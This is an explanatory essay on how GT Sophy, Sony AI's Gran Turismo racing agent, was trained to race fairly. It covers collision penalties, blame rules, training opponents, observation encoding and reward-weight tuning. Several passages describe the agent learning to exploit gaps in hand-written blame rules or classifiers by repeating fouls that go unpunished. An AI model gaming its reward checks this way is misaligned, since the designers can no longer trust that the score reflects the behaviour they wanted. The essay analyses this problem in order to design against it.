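Wurman and colleagues report that their attempts to model blame more accurately produced agents that stewards and test drivers judged much too aggressive. This seems backwards, since a rule that matches stewards' judgments more often should produce an agent they like better. The kinds of errors each penalty produces probably explain the result.

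| Type of contact | Charge for every collision | Blame rule |
|---|---|---|
| Agent at fault, and the rule covers it | Agent pays | Agent pays |
| Agent at fault, but the rule misses it | Agent pays | Free |
| Rival at fault | Agent pays | Free, if the rule is right |

Penalizing the agent for every collision leaves no foul unpunished, but it is often unfair to the agent. Unfair penalties make the agent too cautious, and larger penalties make it more so. A rule that penalizes the agent only when it is at fault may be right far more often and still miss some fouls. The agent can repeat an unpunished foul at every corner to gain places, so even a rare kind can come to dominate its driving.

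Suppose an agent starts training by committing 20 kinds of foul equally often, and a blame rule covers 19 of them. At first, the rule is right about 95 per cent of the agent's fouls. Training makes the agent give up those 19 kinds, because the penalties outweigh the gains, but it still rewards the remaining kind. By the end, nearly all the agent's fouls are of that kind, so the same rule is wrong about nearly all of them.

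The same problem can affect any rule that replaces a human judge. Designers check the rule against cases they have already seen, while training searches for any behaviour that scores well, including behaviour the designers never considered. A human steward can recognise a new kind of foul the first time a driver tries it, but a fixed rule cannot change in response.

One of *Nature*'s referees doubted that sportsmanship was as hard to define as the researchers claimed. The referee thought they simply meant that certain collisions were not allowed, and suggested that they say so and remove the long discussion of etiquette. In their published reply, the researchers said that the line between allowed and forbidden collisions was imprecise and depended on context. They added that if the reward penalises collisions too strongly, the agent hesitates to pass and gives up its driving line to get out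 of opponents' way.

The failure of the blame rules gives the researchers some support, because one of the rules might have worked if a short list of forbidden collisions could capture what stewards wanted. But the team wrote those rules from limited data, so their failure does not prove that a better list was impossible.

### Would more labelled collisions have helped?

With more labels, Sony AI could have trained the classifier it had wanted. A classifier could have combined speeds, angles and positions in ways that are hard to write by hand, and it might well have had fewer gaps than the rules. But Sony AI's *Unveiling Gran Turismo Sophy™* describes the rules of racing as "difficult to encode and difficult to optimize for directly". Labels help mainly with encoding, and they do not stop an agent from searching for the classifier's mistakes.

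A collision classifier's reliability would depend heavily on where its labelled examples came from. Examples from human races would include few of the odd contacts an agent might discover, because most of the drivers would have been trying to avoid a steward's penalty. The classifier would be less reliable on those contacts, and an agent could learn to cause the ones it wrongly labelled as acceptable.

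The obvious remedy is to label the agent's own collisions. After each round of training, stewards would review what the agent had done, the team would add their verdicts to the data, and both classifier and agent would train again, closing the loopholes the agent had just used. This might eventually work in racing, because two cars can touch in a limited number of ways, many of them only slightly different. But it would be slow. The agents in the October event trained on 20 PlayStations for 12 days, or 5,760 hours of game time. At one contact a minute on each machine, that would be about 350,000 contacts, so stewards could review only a small sample. They might not see a loophole that appeared late in training until the next round, more than a week later.

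Labels also cannot settle cases where stewards disagree. If four stewards in ten would penalise a certain kind of shove, a classifier that follows the majority will not penalise it. The agent would learn to race in a way that a large minority of stewards considers unfair.

A classifier that estimates the probability of blame could reduce this problem by charging in proportion:

charge = C × p

where p is the probability that a steward would blame the agent. With C at 400, a disputed shove with p at 0.4 costs 160 units, far more than the 20 it might gain. The shove becomes worthwhile only if p is below 0.05. More labels would make p more reliable, but the agent would still look for fouls that the classifier wrongly scores at 0.01, which would cost 4 units and gain 20.

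A minimum penalty of 25 units for any contact would leave the agent worse off for committing those fouls too, even when the classifier misjudged them. It would also penalize the agent for its rivals' mistakes again, but at 25 units rather than 400, the agent would have much less reason to pull over and let the other cars pass.

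## The three collision penalties used in the races

Three collision penalties replaced the blame rules for both 2021 events, in what Wurman and colleagues call a conservative approach. The training software added them together:

collision penalty = w₁ × any-collision + w₂ × rear-end + w₃ × unsporting-collision

Sony AI set the weights by hand for each track and used the third penalty only at Sarthe. The values below are unweighted, so they show when each penalty applies and how it grows, but not how much it counted relative to the reward for progress.

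### A fixed charge for every contact

any-collision penalty = −max(c₁, c₂, …, c_N)

N is the number of opponents, and cᵢ is 1 if the agent is in contact with opponent i and 0 otherwise. The formula takes the largest cᵢ rather than the sum, so the penalty is −1 for any step in which the agent touches one or more other cars.

As written, the formula applies at every step while contact lasts, up to ten times a second. An agent that rests its bumper against a rival's car and pushes it wide over two seconds is therefore penalized 20 units. The formula penalizes even gentle contact, whereas under a blame rule with a speed threshold, the agent could avoid the penalty by closing in slowly.

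The fixed penalty does not depend on how much harm the contact does. The agent loses 1 unit for a sharp tap that lasts a tenth of a second and ends a rival's race, but 10 units for harmlessly rubbing doors with another car for a second.

This penalty also does not cover fouls without contact. If an agent moves over and forces a rival onto the grass without touching it, the agent receives no collision penalty and earns the passing bonus for the distance the rival loses. The other two penalties have the same gap because they also require contact.

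### A charge for running into the car in front

Wurman and colleagues report that hitting a car from behind was one of the more common ways for the agent to make an opponent lose control and to earn a steward's penalty. They gave it a charge of its own:

rear-end penalty = −Σᵢ cᵢ · fᵢ · ‖v − vᵢ‖²

The contact flag cᵢ is the same as before, and fᵢ is 1 if opponent i is in front of the agent and 0 otherwise. The last factor is the squared length of the difference between the agent's velocity v and the opponent's velocity vᵢ. Unlike the any-collision penalty, this one sums over opponents, so an agent that hits two cars in front of it is penalized for both.

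The researchers squared the difference to discourage faster collisions more strongly. The square also has a physical meaning. If two cars of equal mass m collide and move off together, the impact absorbs energy of

¼ · m · ‖v − vᵢ‖²

For cars of 1,000 kg, that is 2,250 joules at a difference of 3 m/s and 25,000 joules at 10 m/s. The penalty grows in the same proportion.

GT Sophy's rear-end penalty depends on the difference in velocity between the cars rather than the agent's own speed, so the agent can follow closely at high speed. Racing drivers have to get that close to use the slipstream, the disturbed air behind a car, which reduces a follower's drag. Song and colleagues had penalized their overtaking agent by the square of its own speed, so any contact at 300 km/h drew nine times the penalty of any contact at 100 km/h, no matter how hard the cars hit. GT Sophy's rear-end penalty for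 closing on a bumper at 1 m/s is 1 unit at either speed.

Two cars at the same speed still differ in velocity if they are heading in different directions. If both are doing 20 m/s (72 km/h) in a hairpin and their headings are 30 degrees apart, their velocities differ by about 10 m/s and the penalty is about 107 units. An agent that dives across a corner into a rival who is already turning can therefore receive a large penalty, provided that the rival is ahead.

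The requirement that the rival be in front is also the penalty's main weakness, because "in front" means further along the centre line, regardless of who caused the contact. If the agent draws half a metre ahead of a rival and steers into its front wheel, the rear-end penalty is zero. If a rival ahead brakes for no reason and the agent cannot stop, the agent receives the full penalty.

The formula also uses positions and velocities from the end of the step. If the cars met early in that tenth of a second, the impact may already have reduced the difference between their velocities, making the penalty smaller than the closing speed before impact would suggest.

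### The extra charge at Sarthe

The third penalty was another fixed charge:

unsporting-collision penalty = −max(u₁, u₂, …, u_N)

where uᵢ is 1 if the agent has an unsporting collision with opponent i. On a straight, that means the agent ran into the back of the opponent or sideswiped it. In a curve, it means any contact at all, unless the opponent ran into the back of the agent.

Wurman and colleagues write that Sarthe's high speeds and technical difficulty made it particularly hard to train an agent to avoid collisions there. Raising the any-collision penalty made the agent very timid, so they added the unsporting-collision penalty to discourage collisions without this side effect. They do not say why they left it out at Seaside and Maggiore, where the other two penalties were presumably enough.

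A selective penalty can help, as in this hypothetical example. Suppose that over some stretch of racing, an agent expects to cause two collisions and suffer two caused by rivals, and a penalty of 10 units is too small to stop its fouls. Raising the penalty to 50 for every contact deters the fouls, but the agent also expects to lose 100 units for its rivals' mistakes, and it can avoid most of that loss by staying away from other cars.

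The designers could instead keep the 10 units for every contact and add 40 for unsporting ones. If the extra charge catches all of the agent's own fouls and one in four of its rivals', each foul still costs the agent 50 units. Its expected bill for other drivers' mistakes falls from 100 units to 40:

2 × 10 + 0.5 × 40 = 40

The rear-end penalty was not enough on its own at Sarthe. It depends only on the difference in velocity, so a nudge at a relative speed of 1 m/s receives the same penalty on a 300 km/h straight as in a hairpin, although the rival can lose much more on the straight. It also gives little or no penalty for a sideswipe.

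Like the blame rules that had failed, the unsporting-collision penalty relies on a hand-written test for contacts that are probably the agent's fault. Wurman and colleagues do not publish the details of the test, such as where a straight ends and a curve begins, or how it determines which car sideswiped the other. Any such test will miss some fouls, but this time the agent still receives the any-collision penalty for them.

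According to Sony AI, the any-collision penalty kept the agent from finding loopholes, and the two selective penalties let the team further punish clear misconduct without making the agent avoid its opponents.

### Six collisions and what they cost

The following table gives the three penalties for six contacts, each lasting a single step. The velocity differences are in metres per second.

| Contact | Any-collision | Rear-end | Unsporting (Sarthe only) |
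|---|---|---|---|
| Agent runs into the car ahead, difference 3 | −1 | −9 | −1 |
| Agent runs into the car ahead, difference 10 | −1 | −100 | −1 |
| Agent sideswipes a rival level with it on a straight, equal speed | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Rival runs into the back of the agent, difference 10 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| Agent swerves in front of a faster rival, which hits it from behind, difference 10 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
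| Rival sideswipes the agent in a curve, level with it | −1 | 0 | −1 |

All three penalties apply in the first two rows, but only the rear-end penalty grows with the speed difference. A difference of 3 m/s (about 11 km/h) corresponds to a misjudged braking point. A difference of 10 m/s (36 km/h) would put most rivals off the road, and its rear-end penalty is about 11 times as large.

The third penalty increases the total penalty for the sideswipe. The agent has to move sideways to make contact, so the two cars' velocities differ slightly. At 300 km/h, changing heading by 0.7 degrees gives a sideways speed of 1 m/s. The rear-end penalty would be 1 unit if the rival were slightly ahead, but it is zero when the cars are level. The agent would therefore incur only the any-collision penalty at Seaside or Maggiore, while at Sarthe it also incurs the fixed third penalty.

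### Paying for other drivers' mistakes

In the fourth row, a rival runs into the agent from behind and the agent receives a penalty of 1 unit. This is unfair, but the penalty does not decide anyone's result in training, so the harm is in what the agent learns. The penalty lowers the critics' estimate of whatever the agent was doing just before the impact, even if it was simply holding its line. After enough such cases, the critics slightly undervalue staying in front of a close rival.

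Exempting the agent when it is hit from behind would correct this error, but it would also excuse the agent in the fifth row, where it caused the crash by swerving. The data at impact are the same in both rows: the cars are touching, the rival is behind, and the difference in velocity is 10 m/s. A rule that distinguished the two cases would have to use data from the preceding seconds to determine whether the agent moved across too late. The any-collision penalty applies in both cases, so it does not require that judgement.

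It is also the only one of the three penalties that applies to this kind of blocking. The rear-end penalty covers only collisions with opponents in front, and the definition of an unsporting collision excludes those in which a rival runs into the agent. A penalty of one unit, before weighting, therefore has to discourage a manoeuvre that the passing bonus rewards. The risk of spinning off the track also gives the agent an incentive to avoid a heavy impact, but a light one may not carry that risk.

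The last row is the least fair to the agent. When a rival drives into its side in a curve at Sarthe, the agent receives both fixed penalties, just as it would for sideswiping the rival on a straight. Two cars in a curve often compete for the same piece of road, and fault is hard to judge from their positions, which may be why the designers penalized collisions in curves so broadly.

Of the three, the rear-end penalty could punish the agent most heavily for an accident it did not cause. If a rival spins and stops across the road, and the agent arrives at 50 m/s with no time to brake, the penalty is 2,500 units, about 278 times the penalty for the shove at 3 m/s. The formula does not consider whether the agent could have avoided the car, as a steward would. The penalty is still partly useful, because an agent that learns to expect accidents ahead will sometimes be able to steer around them.

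The October agent did not learn to keep away from other cars. Sony AI published an interactive plot for a moment in the October event when GT Sophy was alongside a rival on a straight. It shows the future reward a critic predicts for each combination of steering and throttle. When a reader drags GT Sophy's car closer to the rival, driving straight remains the preferred choice, and the predicted reward drops sharply only for steering into the rival. The designers wanted this pattern, but one moment from one race cannot show how general it was, or how much of it came from the penalties rather than from the agent's skill and training opponents.

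### Removing the penalties

Wurman and colleagues tested the penalties by training new agents without some of them and racing these agents at Sarthe. Four cars driven by a new agent raced against four copies of the October GT Sophy. Each published result gives a team score and a count of questionable collisions, both averaged over ten races of seven laps.

The team score uses the points from the 2021 events, without the doubling for Sarthe. First through eighth place earn 10, 8, 6, 5, 4, 3, 2 and 1 points. The total is 39, so two equal teams would average 19.5 each. A team's score can range from 10, for the last four places, to 29, for the first four.

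Questionable collisions are contacts that the software flags automatically. Wurman and colleagues describe the count as a rough indication of possible penalties, and Sony AI describes it as the number of collisions that the agents "may have caused". Neither account gives the rule the software uses to flag them.

The researchers compared three versions of the reward function. The baseline had all three collision penalties, the second version kept only the two selective ones, dropping the any-collision penalty, and the third had none. Agents trained with fewer penalties were notably more aggressive, and test drivers and stewards judged the agents from both reduced versions much too unsportsmanlike.

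Wurman and colleagues plotted these results as points without printing their values. The scale for questionable collisions runs to 120, compared with 50 on a similar chart for agents trained against different opponents, which suggests some of the agents with missing penalties collided very often. A race with 100 questionable collisions would average 25 for each of the four cars, or between three and four per car per lap.

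The second version is the most informative. Its agents were still penalized for running into cars ahead, for sideswipes on straights and for most contact in curves. Only the remaining contacts went unpenalized, including those in which a rival ran into the agent. This was close to what the blame rules had tried to do, and it failed in the same direction. That result supports Sony AI's claim that the small penalty for every contact was needed to close loopholes, even with two other penalties covering the most obvious fouls.

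The experiment does not show how much the selective penalties contributed. Measuring that would require testing one version with only the any-collision penalty and another without the unsporting-collision penalty. Wurman and colleagues report that raising the any-collision penalty at Sarthe produced timid agents, but they give no scores or collision counts for those agents.

The third version shows that the reward an agent loses when a crash slows it down is not enough to keep it from fouling. Experts found the driving of agents trained this way unacceptable.

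A collision count gives equal weight to a tap that spins a rival's car and one that has no effect, and it leaves out fouls without contact. The rule for counting collisions is unpublished and may also have gaps, as the blame rules did. The stewards and test drivers judged the driving for themselves, and they agreed with the count about which agents were worse. Wurman and colleagues do not say how many people judged the agents, how many races they watched, or whether they knew which agent they were judging.

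The opponents in the test were all copies of GT Sophy, so they braked at much the same points as the agents they raced. The collision count is therefore a poor measure of how often an agent would hit a human driver who braked early. The researchers also don't mention any steward slowing the offenders during these races. If none did, an aggressive team kept every place it gained by contact and scored higher than it would have under normal officiating.

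### Collision penalties in later agents

The vision-based agent that Lee and colleagues trained in 2025 for *Gran Turismo 7* has two collision penalties. One is a fixed penalty for any contact with an opponent, with a weight of 6. The other is the squared difference in speed at the time of the collision, with a weight of 0.5. The agent has no separate penalty for unsporting collisions, even at Sarthe, one of the three tracks they used.

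These published weights allow a comparison with the gains from a foul. If speeds are in metres per second, running into another car with a difference of 3 m/s costs

6 + 0.5 × 9 = 10.5 units

for a single step of contact, and a difference of 10 m/s costs 56. The agent earns 3 units for every metre it gains on a nearby rival, so setting a rival back 20 metres is worth 60. A shove can therefore still pay, as long as the contact is short and does not slow the agent too much. But a clean pass over the same distance also earns 60 units, with nothing to subtract. Once an agent can pass cleanly, even a moderate charge is enough to make the clean pass the better choice.

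Lee and colleagues' speed-dependent penalty applies regardless of which car is in front. If a rival hits the agent from behind at a speed difference of 10 m/s, the agent receives the full 56-unit penalty, whereas the 2021 version would have applied only the fixed penalty. This could have made the agent drive timidly, but it trained only against the built-in AI, which is slower and would seldom catch it from behind.

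Sophy's developers measured sportsmanship by car collision time, the total time the agent spent touching other cars in a four-lap race against 19 built-in drivers, regardless of who was at fault. From each training run they chose the version with the largest winning margin, provided that its collision time was lower than a human champion's worst result from three attempts at each track. A version gained no advantage from staying further below that limit.

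At Sarthe, the chosen agents still spent more time in contact than the champion did over the full evaluation of 500 races each. Most of the collisions happened at the first corner. Lee and colleagues also trained a version of GT Sophy for comparison. It had less contact at that corner, which they attribute to its exact information about other cars' positions.

The newer GT Sophy that Ma and colleagues used as their baseline in November 2025 also has a fixed penalty for any collision. They describe its second penalty as a complex one that is again meant to depend on fault, and that penalizes the agent by the square of the difference in velocity if the agent was to blame. The speed-dependent penalty in 2021 depended only on whether the other car was ahead, apart from speed. A test of fault could also cover a heavy sideswipe, and it could excuse an agent that hits a rival who has spun across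 its path.

Ma and colleagues do not publish the fault test. Their experiments compare whole reward functions, so they do not show whether the test improves the agent's driving. An agent wrongly cleared of a foul still receives the fixed penalty, while an agent wrongly blamed for a rival's mistake is penalized for the full speed of the impact.

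## Training opponents and driving skill

The collision penalties fix the price of each contact, but the agent learns how often to expect contact from the cars it trains with. The value of a risky move, such as a late pass on the inside of a corner, is roughly

value = gain − C × p

where the gain is the reward for making the move, C is the charge for a collision and p is the chance of one. The designers choose C. The chance p depends on how the other drivers behave and on how precisely the agent can place its car among them. If its training opponents always make room, the agent learns moves that cause collisions with drivers who don't. If they hit it constantly, it learns to keep away even from drivers who would have left it room. The same reward function can therefore produce a reckless agent or a timid one.

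### Why copies of itself were poor opponents

Many game-playing programs improve through self-play, competing against copies of themselves. Wurman and colleagues found that straightforward self-play was inadequate for GT Sophy. A human entering a difficult corner may brake a fraction of a second earlier than the agent would, and an agent that has raced only its own copies has never had to allow for this.

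Suppose the agent is 3 metres behind a human at 200 km/h, and both cars can slow by at most 20 m/s every second. The human brakes earlier than the agent predicted, and the agent brakes 0.2 seconds after the human, when it is already travelling 4 m/s faster. It cannot brake any harder, so the difference remains, and it hits the human's bumper about 0.65 seconds later. To avoid contact if the braking lasts 1.5 seconds, the agent would have needed a gap of about 6 metres before the human braked.

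A copy of the agent brakes at the same place as the agent, so a gap of 3 metres is safe in training. The rear-end penalty for the collision with the human would be 16 units before weighting. But an agent that trained only against copies of itself would seldom have received that penalty for this mistake, so it would have learned little from it about leaving more room.

In the race, a steward would penalise the agent because it was the car behind. Wurman and colleagues contrast this with Go and chess, where a player's poor move does not get the opponent penalised. A chess program that has faced only strong copies of itself may never have seen a particular blunder, but it still benefits when an opponent makes one. A racing agent can be penalised because of another driver's poor choice, so it has to prepare for worse driving than its own.

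Wurman and colleagues write that eight GT Sophy cars starting a race at Sarthe might get through the first chicane fairly smoothly, while starts against humans were always chaotic, with a fair amount of bumping.

Sophy's developers trained it against a mixture of the game's built-in AI and agents from earlier experiments. The built-in AI is slower, so racing against it presumably gave Sophy practice at approaching drivers who brake earlier than it does.

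### Three groups of training opponents

To measure how much the opponents mattered, the researchers trained five agents from scratch against each of three groups: the built-in AI alone, previously trained agents that were prone to cause accidents, and the mixture used for the October GT Sophy, which combined the built-in AI with well-behaved earlier agents. They then raced each agent's team of four cars against four copies of the October GT Sophy at Sarthe, in the same format as the penalty tests. A team score of 19.5 is a tie.

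The agents trained against the mixture had the best overall results on team score and questionable collisions. Wurman and colleagues again published these results only as a chart without printed values, so the exact margins are unavailable.

Agents trained only against the built-in AI had middling scores and caused many collisions. Sony AI attributes this to the built-in cars behaving too much alike for the agents to learn how to deal with other kinds of opponents. Wurman and colleagues describe the same agents as too aggressive. Their collisions could come from taking too many risks or from misjudging what rivals would do, and the collision count alone is not enough to tell which. Training in which passing was too easy could cause either problem.

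The agents trained against accident-prone opponents were not very competitive. Sony AI compares their behaviour to "learned helplessness", the psychological term for giving up after repeated harm that one cannot control. These agents had learned that a collision was likely whenever another car was near, so they stayed away from other cars, even when racing the October GT Sophy, which would have given them more room.

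An example with invented numbers shows how one penalty can produce all three results. Suppose a pass earns 20 units of reward and a collision loses 100. If the chance of contact is 2 per cent against the built-in AI, the pass is worth 18 units on average, and the agent attempts it readily. At 10 per cent against the mixture, it is worth 10 units, and the agent has a reason to wait for a safer opening. At 40 per cent against accident-prone rivals, it is worth −20 units, and the agent stays behind. The designers could cut the penalty to 25 units to make the last agent attempt the pass, but this would also reduce the penalty for collisions that were the agent's own fault.

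The experiment somewhat favoured the agents trained against the mixture, because they had trained against well-behaved earlier versions of GT Sophy and then raced against a well-behaved version. The margins might have been different against humans. The experiment also included no agents trained only against copies of themselves, so the evidence against self-play comes from the researchers' account of the project.

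The built-in AI was an adequate training opponent for Lee and colleagues' vision-based agent, but they also evaluated that agent only against built-in drivers. GT Sophy had to race humans, who were faster and less predictable.

### Practising situations that seldom occur

Even with suitable opponents, an agent may rarely face situations that require a particular skill, which Wurman and colleagues call the exposure problem. To make a slingshot pass, for example, a car must follow a rival closely down a long straight and use the slipstream to gain speed before pulling out. The opportunity may arise only a few times in a race, or not at all. If the rival always keeps to the right, the agent learns to pass only on the left, and a human can block it by driving on the left.

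The team trained the agent by starting it in prepared situations. In the general ones, it drove with zero, one, two, three or seven opponents nearby, at random places on the track and with random speeds and gaps. T. Grossenbacher, a retired competitive Gran Turismo player, helped identify other situations that were likely to decide a race. Sony AI's *How to Train Your Race Car* (2022) describes practice in crowded starts from every grid position, and in passing and defending in particular corners among randomly chosen opponents. For slipstream passes, the team used simple controllers that kept a rival on a set line, such as the left side of the straight.

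At Sarthe, the agent also practised recovering from its own errors. When it lost control of the car during an evaluation, the software recorded the situation from shortly before the error and started further training runs from that point.

The agent could also lose a skill it had learned. Its training records came from many situations, and if a random sample contained too few from one of them, its performance there could get worse. To prevent this, the team stored the records in eight to ten tables and drew a fixed share of every sample from each table. In team races against a slightly weaker version of GT Sophy, agents with the full training averaged 19.73 points. Agents trained without the slipstream practice averaged 18.57, and those that also had all their records in one table averaged 16.73.

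These scores measure how well the agents competed, not how fairly they drove. But skill affects conduct, because an agent that can pass on either side has less to gain by pushing a rival out of the way. Removing only the controllers that held a set line lowered the score slightly, to 19.41. The opponents in this test were other GT Sophy cars, which may not have used the defensive lines that the controllers were meant to imitate.

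### What the agent knew about nearby cars

An agent can drive safely beside another car only if its observations show where that car is and what it is doing. Sony AI tried three ways of encoding this information.

The first used up to two dozen virtual rays, which spread out from the agent's car and measured the distance to any opponent they struck. If 24 rays point in evenly spaced directions, neighbouring rays are about 2.6 metres apart at a distance of 10 metres, so a car seen from behind can fit between them. One car could also hide another. The rays gave no direct information about speed, and a network without memory cannot work it out by comparing successive distances, so the agent might detect a car ahead without detecting that it was braking.

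The second encoding divided the area around the agent into a grid and filled each occupied cell with details of the nearest car in it, such as its velocity and steering angle. This showed whether that car was slowing down, but left out any other car in the same cell. When a rival moved even a few centimetres across a cell boundary, its details moved to a different set of inputs, and the network's predictions could change abruptly. More training data might have smoothed out these changes, but only for positions that the training opponents often occupied, and human drivers might have placed their cars elsewhere.

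The final version used two lists, one for cars ahead and one for cars behind, each ordered from closest to farthest. They gave the relative position, velocity and acceleration of every car up to 60 metres ahead (75 at Sarthe) or 20 metres behind. No nearby car could disappear from view, and a car's details changed position in a list only when the order of the cars changed. Reliably seeing its rivals let the agent race close to them without treating every one as a likely collision.

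A rival approaching from behind at 10 m/s appeared in the lists only two seconds before it drew level. The agent also treated each rival as a single point, so it could not see which way the car was facing, although a car turned sideways blocks much more of the road. Sony AI reports that a later vision-based agent outperformed GT Sophy on a Tokyo track because it could see opponents' orientation. The positions in the lists were exact, however, an advantage a real racing car would not have. Lee and colleagues point out that such information is easy to obtain in a simulator but difficult to obtain in the real world.

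The agent's training opponents could all see behind them as clearly as in front. Human players have to use mirrors or look around, so they may fail to notice a car beside them. Wurman and colleagues mention this difference to explain that GT Sophy did not deliberately exploit human blind spots. The difference also means the agent had no practice with drivers who turned into a corner without seeing the agent's car.

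### Why the charge for every collision no longer caused timidity

The final reward function went back to penalising the agent for any contact, like the one that produced the early timid agents. Sony AI says the agent could now race competitively with this penalty because it drove better around other cars and had better training opponents. The team attributes the better driving to larger networks, better learning algorithms, practice in prepared situations and the new encoding of nearby cars.

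These reasons match the two parts of the expected charge, C × (a + b). Better driving reduces a, the collisions the agent causes, and better-behaved opponents reduce b, the collisions others cause. If the chance of contact in the earlier example of a rival alongside falls from one in five to one in 50, the expected charge falls from 100 units to 10. The agent would lose more than that by braking, so it should hold its line.

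The agents improved gradually, and those that raced in July were still too timid. Michael Spranger, then Sony AI's chief operating officer, says in Digital Trends' *Gran Turismo Sophy devs explain how it taught an AI racer sportsmanlike conduct* that they lost because of their timidity.

Some of this timidity had little to do with collision risk. At Sarthe, GT Sophy drove more slowly than it should have when a rival was 40 to 80 metres ahead. One of its cars set the fastest lap of the night, 3:13.225, when it was alone after a spin. Sony AI confirmed the problem by testing agents behind a car about 60 metres away, then examined their training records and found very few examples with opponents 30 to 75 metres ahead. The agents were relying too heavily on an input that showed only whether a car was within 75 metres, instead of using its exact distance and speed. Reducing the collision penalties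 might have made the agent more aggressive at close range without fixing the cause.

Before October, the team removed that input and added practice at catching cars from those distances. It also replaced the separate policies for driving alone and in traffic with a single network that had four hidden layers instead of two. To teach the agent to defend against faster rivals, the team trained successively better opponents and made sure they drove fairly. In the October race at Sarthe, one GT Sophy car passed Tomoaki Yamanaka near where he had overtaken it in July, and it did not yield when the two cars were nearly wheel to wheel.

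Sony AI changed all of these things in the same 111 days, so the race results cannot show how much each contributed. Some candidate agents timidly moved aside when a human driver lunged at them from a safe distance. The team discovered this only in tests with human drivers, because other AI cars had never made such a move.

### Choosing opponents by hand

The results were so sensitive to the choice of opponents that Sony AI's researchers selected them by hand. According to the Gran Turismo website, they had to balance the group so that the agent had competitive races without becoming too aggressive or too timid for humans.

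The team's judgement of good conduct therefore shaped the training through both the penalties and the choice of opponents. The reward function could not recognise every foul, but the researchers could leave out an opponent that drove badly, which changed what the agent learned without changing any formula.

The result is hard to repeat because the agent's driving depends on the opponents it trained against. Another team could copy the reward function exactly and still train an agent that drives differently, because its opponents would be different. Wurman and colleagues published approximate code that draws opponents from a weighted pool, but not the trained opponents themselves. Those opponents came from earlier experiments, whose results also depended on the opponents used. In addition, the commercial versions of the game do not let outside programs drive the cars. Polyphony Digital has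 given a small number of universities and research facilities access to the necessary interface.

Sony AI suggests that it may be possible to automate more of the opponent selection. An automatic system would need a way to measure how fairly agents drive. If it used a collision count that missed some fouls, it could fill the training races with agents that commit those fouls.

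## How reward weights and finished agents were chosen

Sony AI's team also manually chose the weights in GT Sophy's reward function and the trained policies that raced. Stewards and test drivers influenced both choices, but the team never used their rulings as a training signal.

The experts influenced the agents more slowly, by watching them race and objecting to what they saw. The engineers then changed a reward term, a weight or the training opponents and trained a new agent. The team had written the blame rules because agents proved too timid against test drivers, and it replaced those rules after complaints of shoving. These objections applied to an agent's driving as a whole, so they gave the engineers much less information than a ruling on each collision would have.

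Neither Wurman and colleagues nor Sony AI reports how many stewards the team consulted, how often the stewards agreed, or how many test drivers there were.

A later experiment gives a rough idea of how much people who know the game disagree. Ma and colleagues asked ten of them to compare pairs of agents in a blind test and pick the one that better combined winning with fair driving. Two people chose the same agent 78.5 per cent of the time, where coin tosses would have matched 50 per cent of the time. If every pair had a right answer, and each person found it with the same probability q, then

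q² + (1 − q)² = 0.785

which gives a q of about 0.88. On that assumption, each person was wrong about one pair in eight. They were comparing speed as well as manners, so stewards ruling on single collisions might agree more often or less.

### Setting the weights

A weight sets how much one term of the reward counts relative to the others. If the passing bonus has a weight of 1 and the any-collision penalty a weight of 10, one step of contact with a rival cancels the reward for gaining ten metres on it. Raising the passing weight to 2 reduces that distance to five metres, even though the collision weight hasn't changed. The engineers therefore could not tune one term without affecting the others.

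Doubling every weight leaves the ratios between them unchanged, but it can still change what the agent learns. GT Sophy's algorithm gives the agent a small bonus for varying its actions, so that it keeps exploring. That bonus is fixed, so doubling the other rewards halves its relative value and the agent explores less.

The team could try only a few combinations of settings. In replies to referees that Nature published, the researchers say they chose many training settings by trial and error or by trying a limited range of values. They focused mostly on varying the agent's observations and rewards. The project began with ten PlayStations and ended with more than 1,000, but each experiment occupied 10 to 20 of them for 7 to 12 days.

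The team did not have time to search for the best reward weights systematically. The reward function for Sarthe had seven terms. With the weight on progress fixed and three values tried for each of the other six, there are 3⁶ = 729 combinations. Training five agents on each, to allow for luck, would take 3,645 training runs. A thousand PlayStations can support 50 runs at a time, so the search would need 73 rounds of 12 days, or about two years and five months. The team had 111 days between the two events. The researchers told the referees that their settings were good enough, but that they could not say whether better ones existed.

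### Finding out which penalty an agent responds to

When a test driver complains that an agent shoved a rival, the engineers need to know whether the agent predicted the contact and went ahead because the penalty weight was too low, or failed to predict it. In the second case, a higher weight could make the agent timid without making it any better at judging gaps. In the code that Wurman and colleagues published, GT Sophy's critic networks predict only the total reward, so they could not directly show which explanation was right.

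A method from some of the same researchers addresses this problem. MacGlashan, Archer and colleagues (2022), in *Value Function Decomposition for Iterative Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, train a critic to make a separate prediction for each reward term. Six of the paper's seven authors also worked on GT Sophy. If Qᵢ is the predicted future total of term i and wᵢ its weight, the overall prediction is

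Q = w₁Q₁ + w₂Q₂ + … + w_mQ_m

where m is the number of terms. The agent still chooses its actions by the overall Q, but the engineers can now read the parts.

The method might apply to racing as follows. Suppose the critic predicts that diving to the inside of a corner, compared with staying behind, will add 20 units of passing bonus and 1.5 units of any-collision penalty, before weighting. With a passing weight of 1 and a collision weight of 10, the move has a net value of 20 − 15 = 5 and the agent attempts it, but with a collision weight of 20 the net value is 20 − 30 = −10 and the agent waits. The engineers could calculate that the decision changes at a collision weight of about 13 without training another agent.

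This calculation is limited because each Qᵢ predicts what will happen if the agent keeps driving as it does now. An agent trained with the new weight would drive differently, and might learn a foul that the current one never tries. The separate predictions can help explain an agent's behavior, but testing a new weight still requires training a new agent.

MacGlashan and colleagues also measure each term's influence, which is roughly how far the agent's preferred action would move if that term were removed. A term can have a large predicted value but almost no influence. For example, in a tight pack where a collision is likely whatever the agent does, the collision penalty may be similarly large for every steering angle and so have little effect on which one the agent chooses. Raising the penalty's weight would lower the critic's value estimate for the whole situation, and the agent might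 learn to avoid packs altogether.

The method could be used to diagnose problems with GT Sophy's penalties, but its tests provide little evidence of how well it would work on them. MacGlashan and colleagues compared it with an ordinary algorithm on eight standard control tasks, including making a simulated two-legged robot walk. A simple version learned less well than the ordinary algorithm, but a corrected version did slightly better on average. On one task, rare events caused large prediction errors that impaired learning until the researchers added a correction for conflicts between the terms. Heavy collisions in racing are also rare and carry large penalties, so an agent like GT Sophy might need the same correction.

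### Why one training run produces different drivers

The training software saved the policy at regular intervals. Policies from the same run behaved differently even though they had the same reward function and opponents, so the choice of weights alone did not determine how the agent would drive.

Wurman and colleagues explain that once training converges, the policy stops improving overall but keeps changing, because the agent still experiments and the software still adjusts the policy using random samples of recent driving. One saved policy may be slightly better than the last at slipstream passes and slightly worse in the chicane. Even with the full training programme, the agent's success rate in a slipstream test kept rising and falling.

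This is partly because the policy learns from a store of only ten million driving records. If 20 PlayStations each recorded five of the agent's cars ten times a second, they would fill the store in less than three hours. Training took up to 12 days, so the policy learns mostly from its own recent driving. If few rivals braked early during that driving, the agent has had little recent practice in avoiding them.

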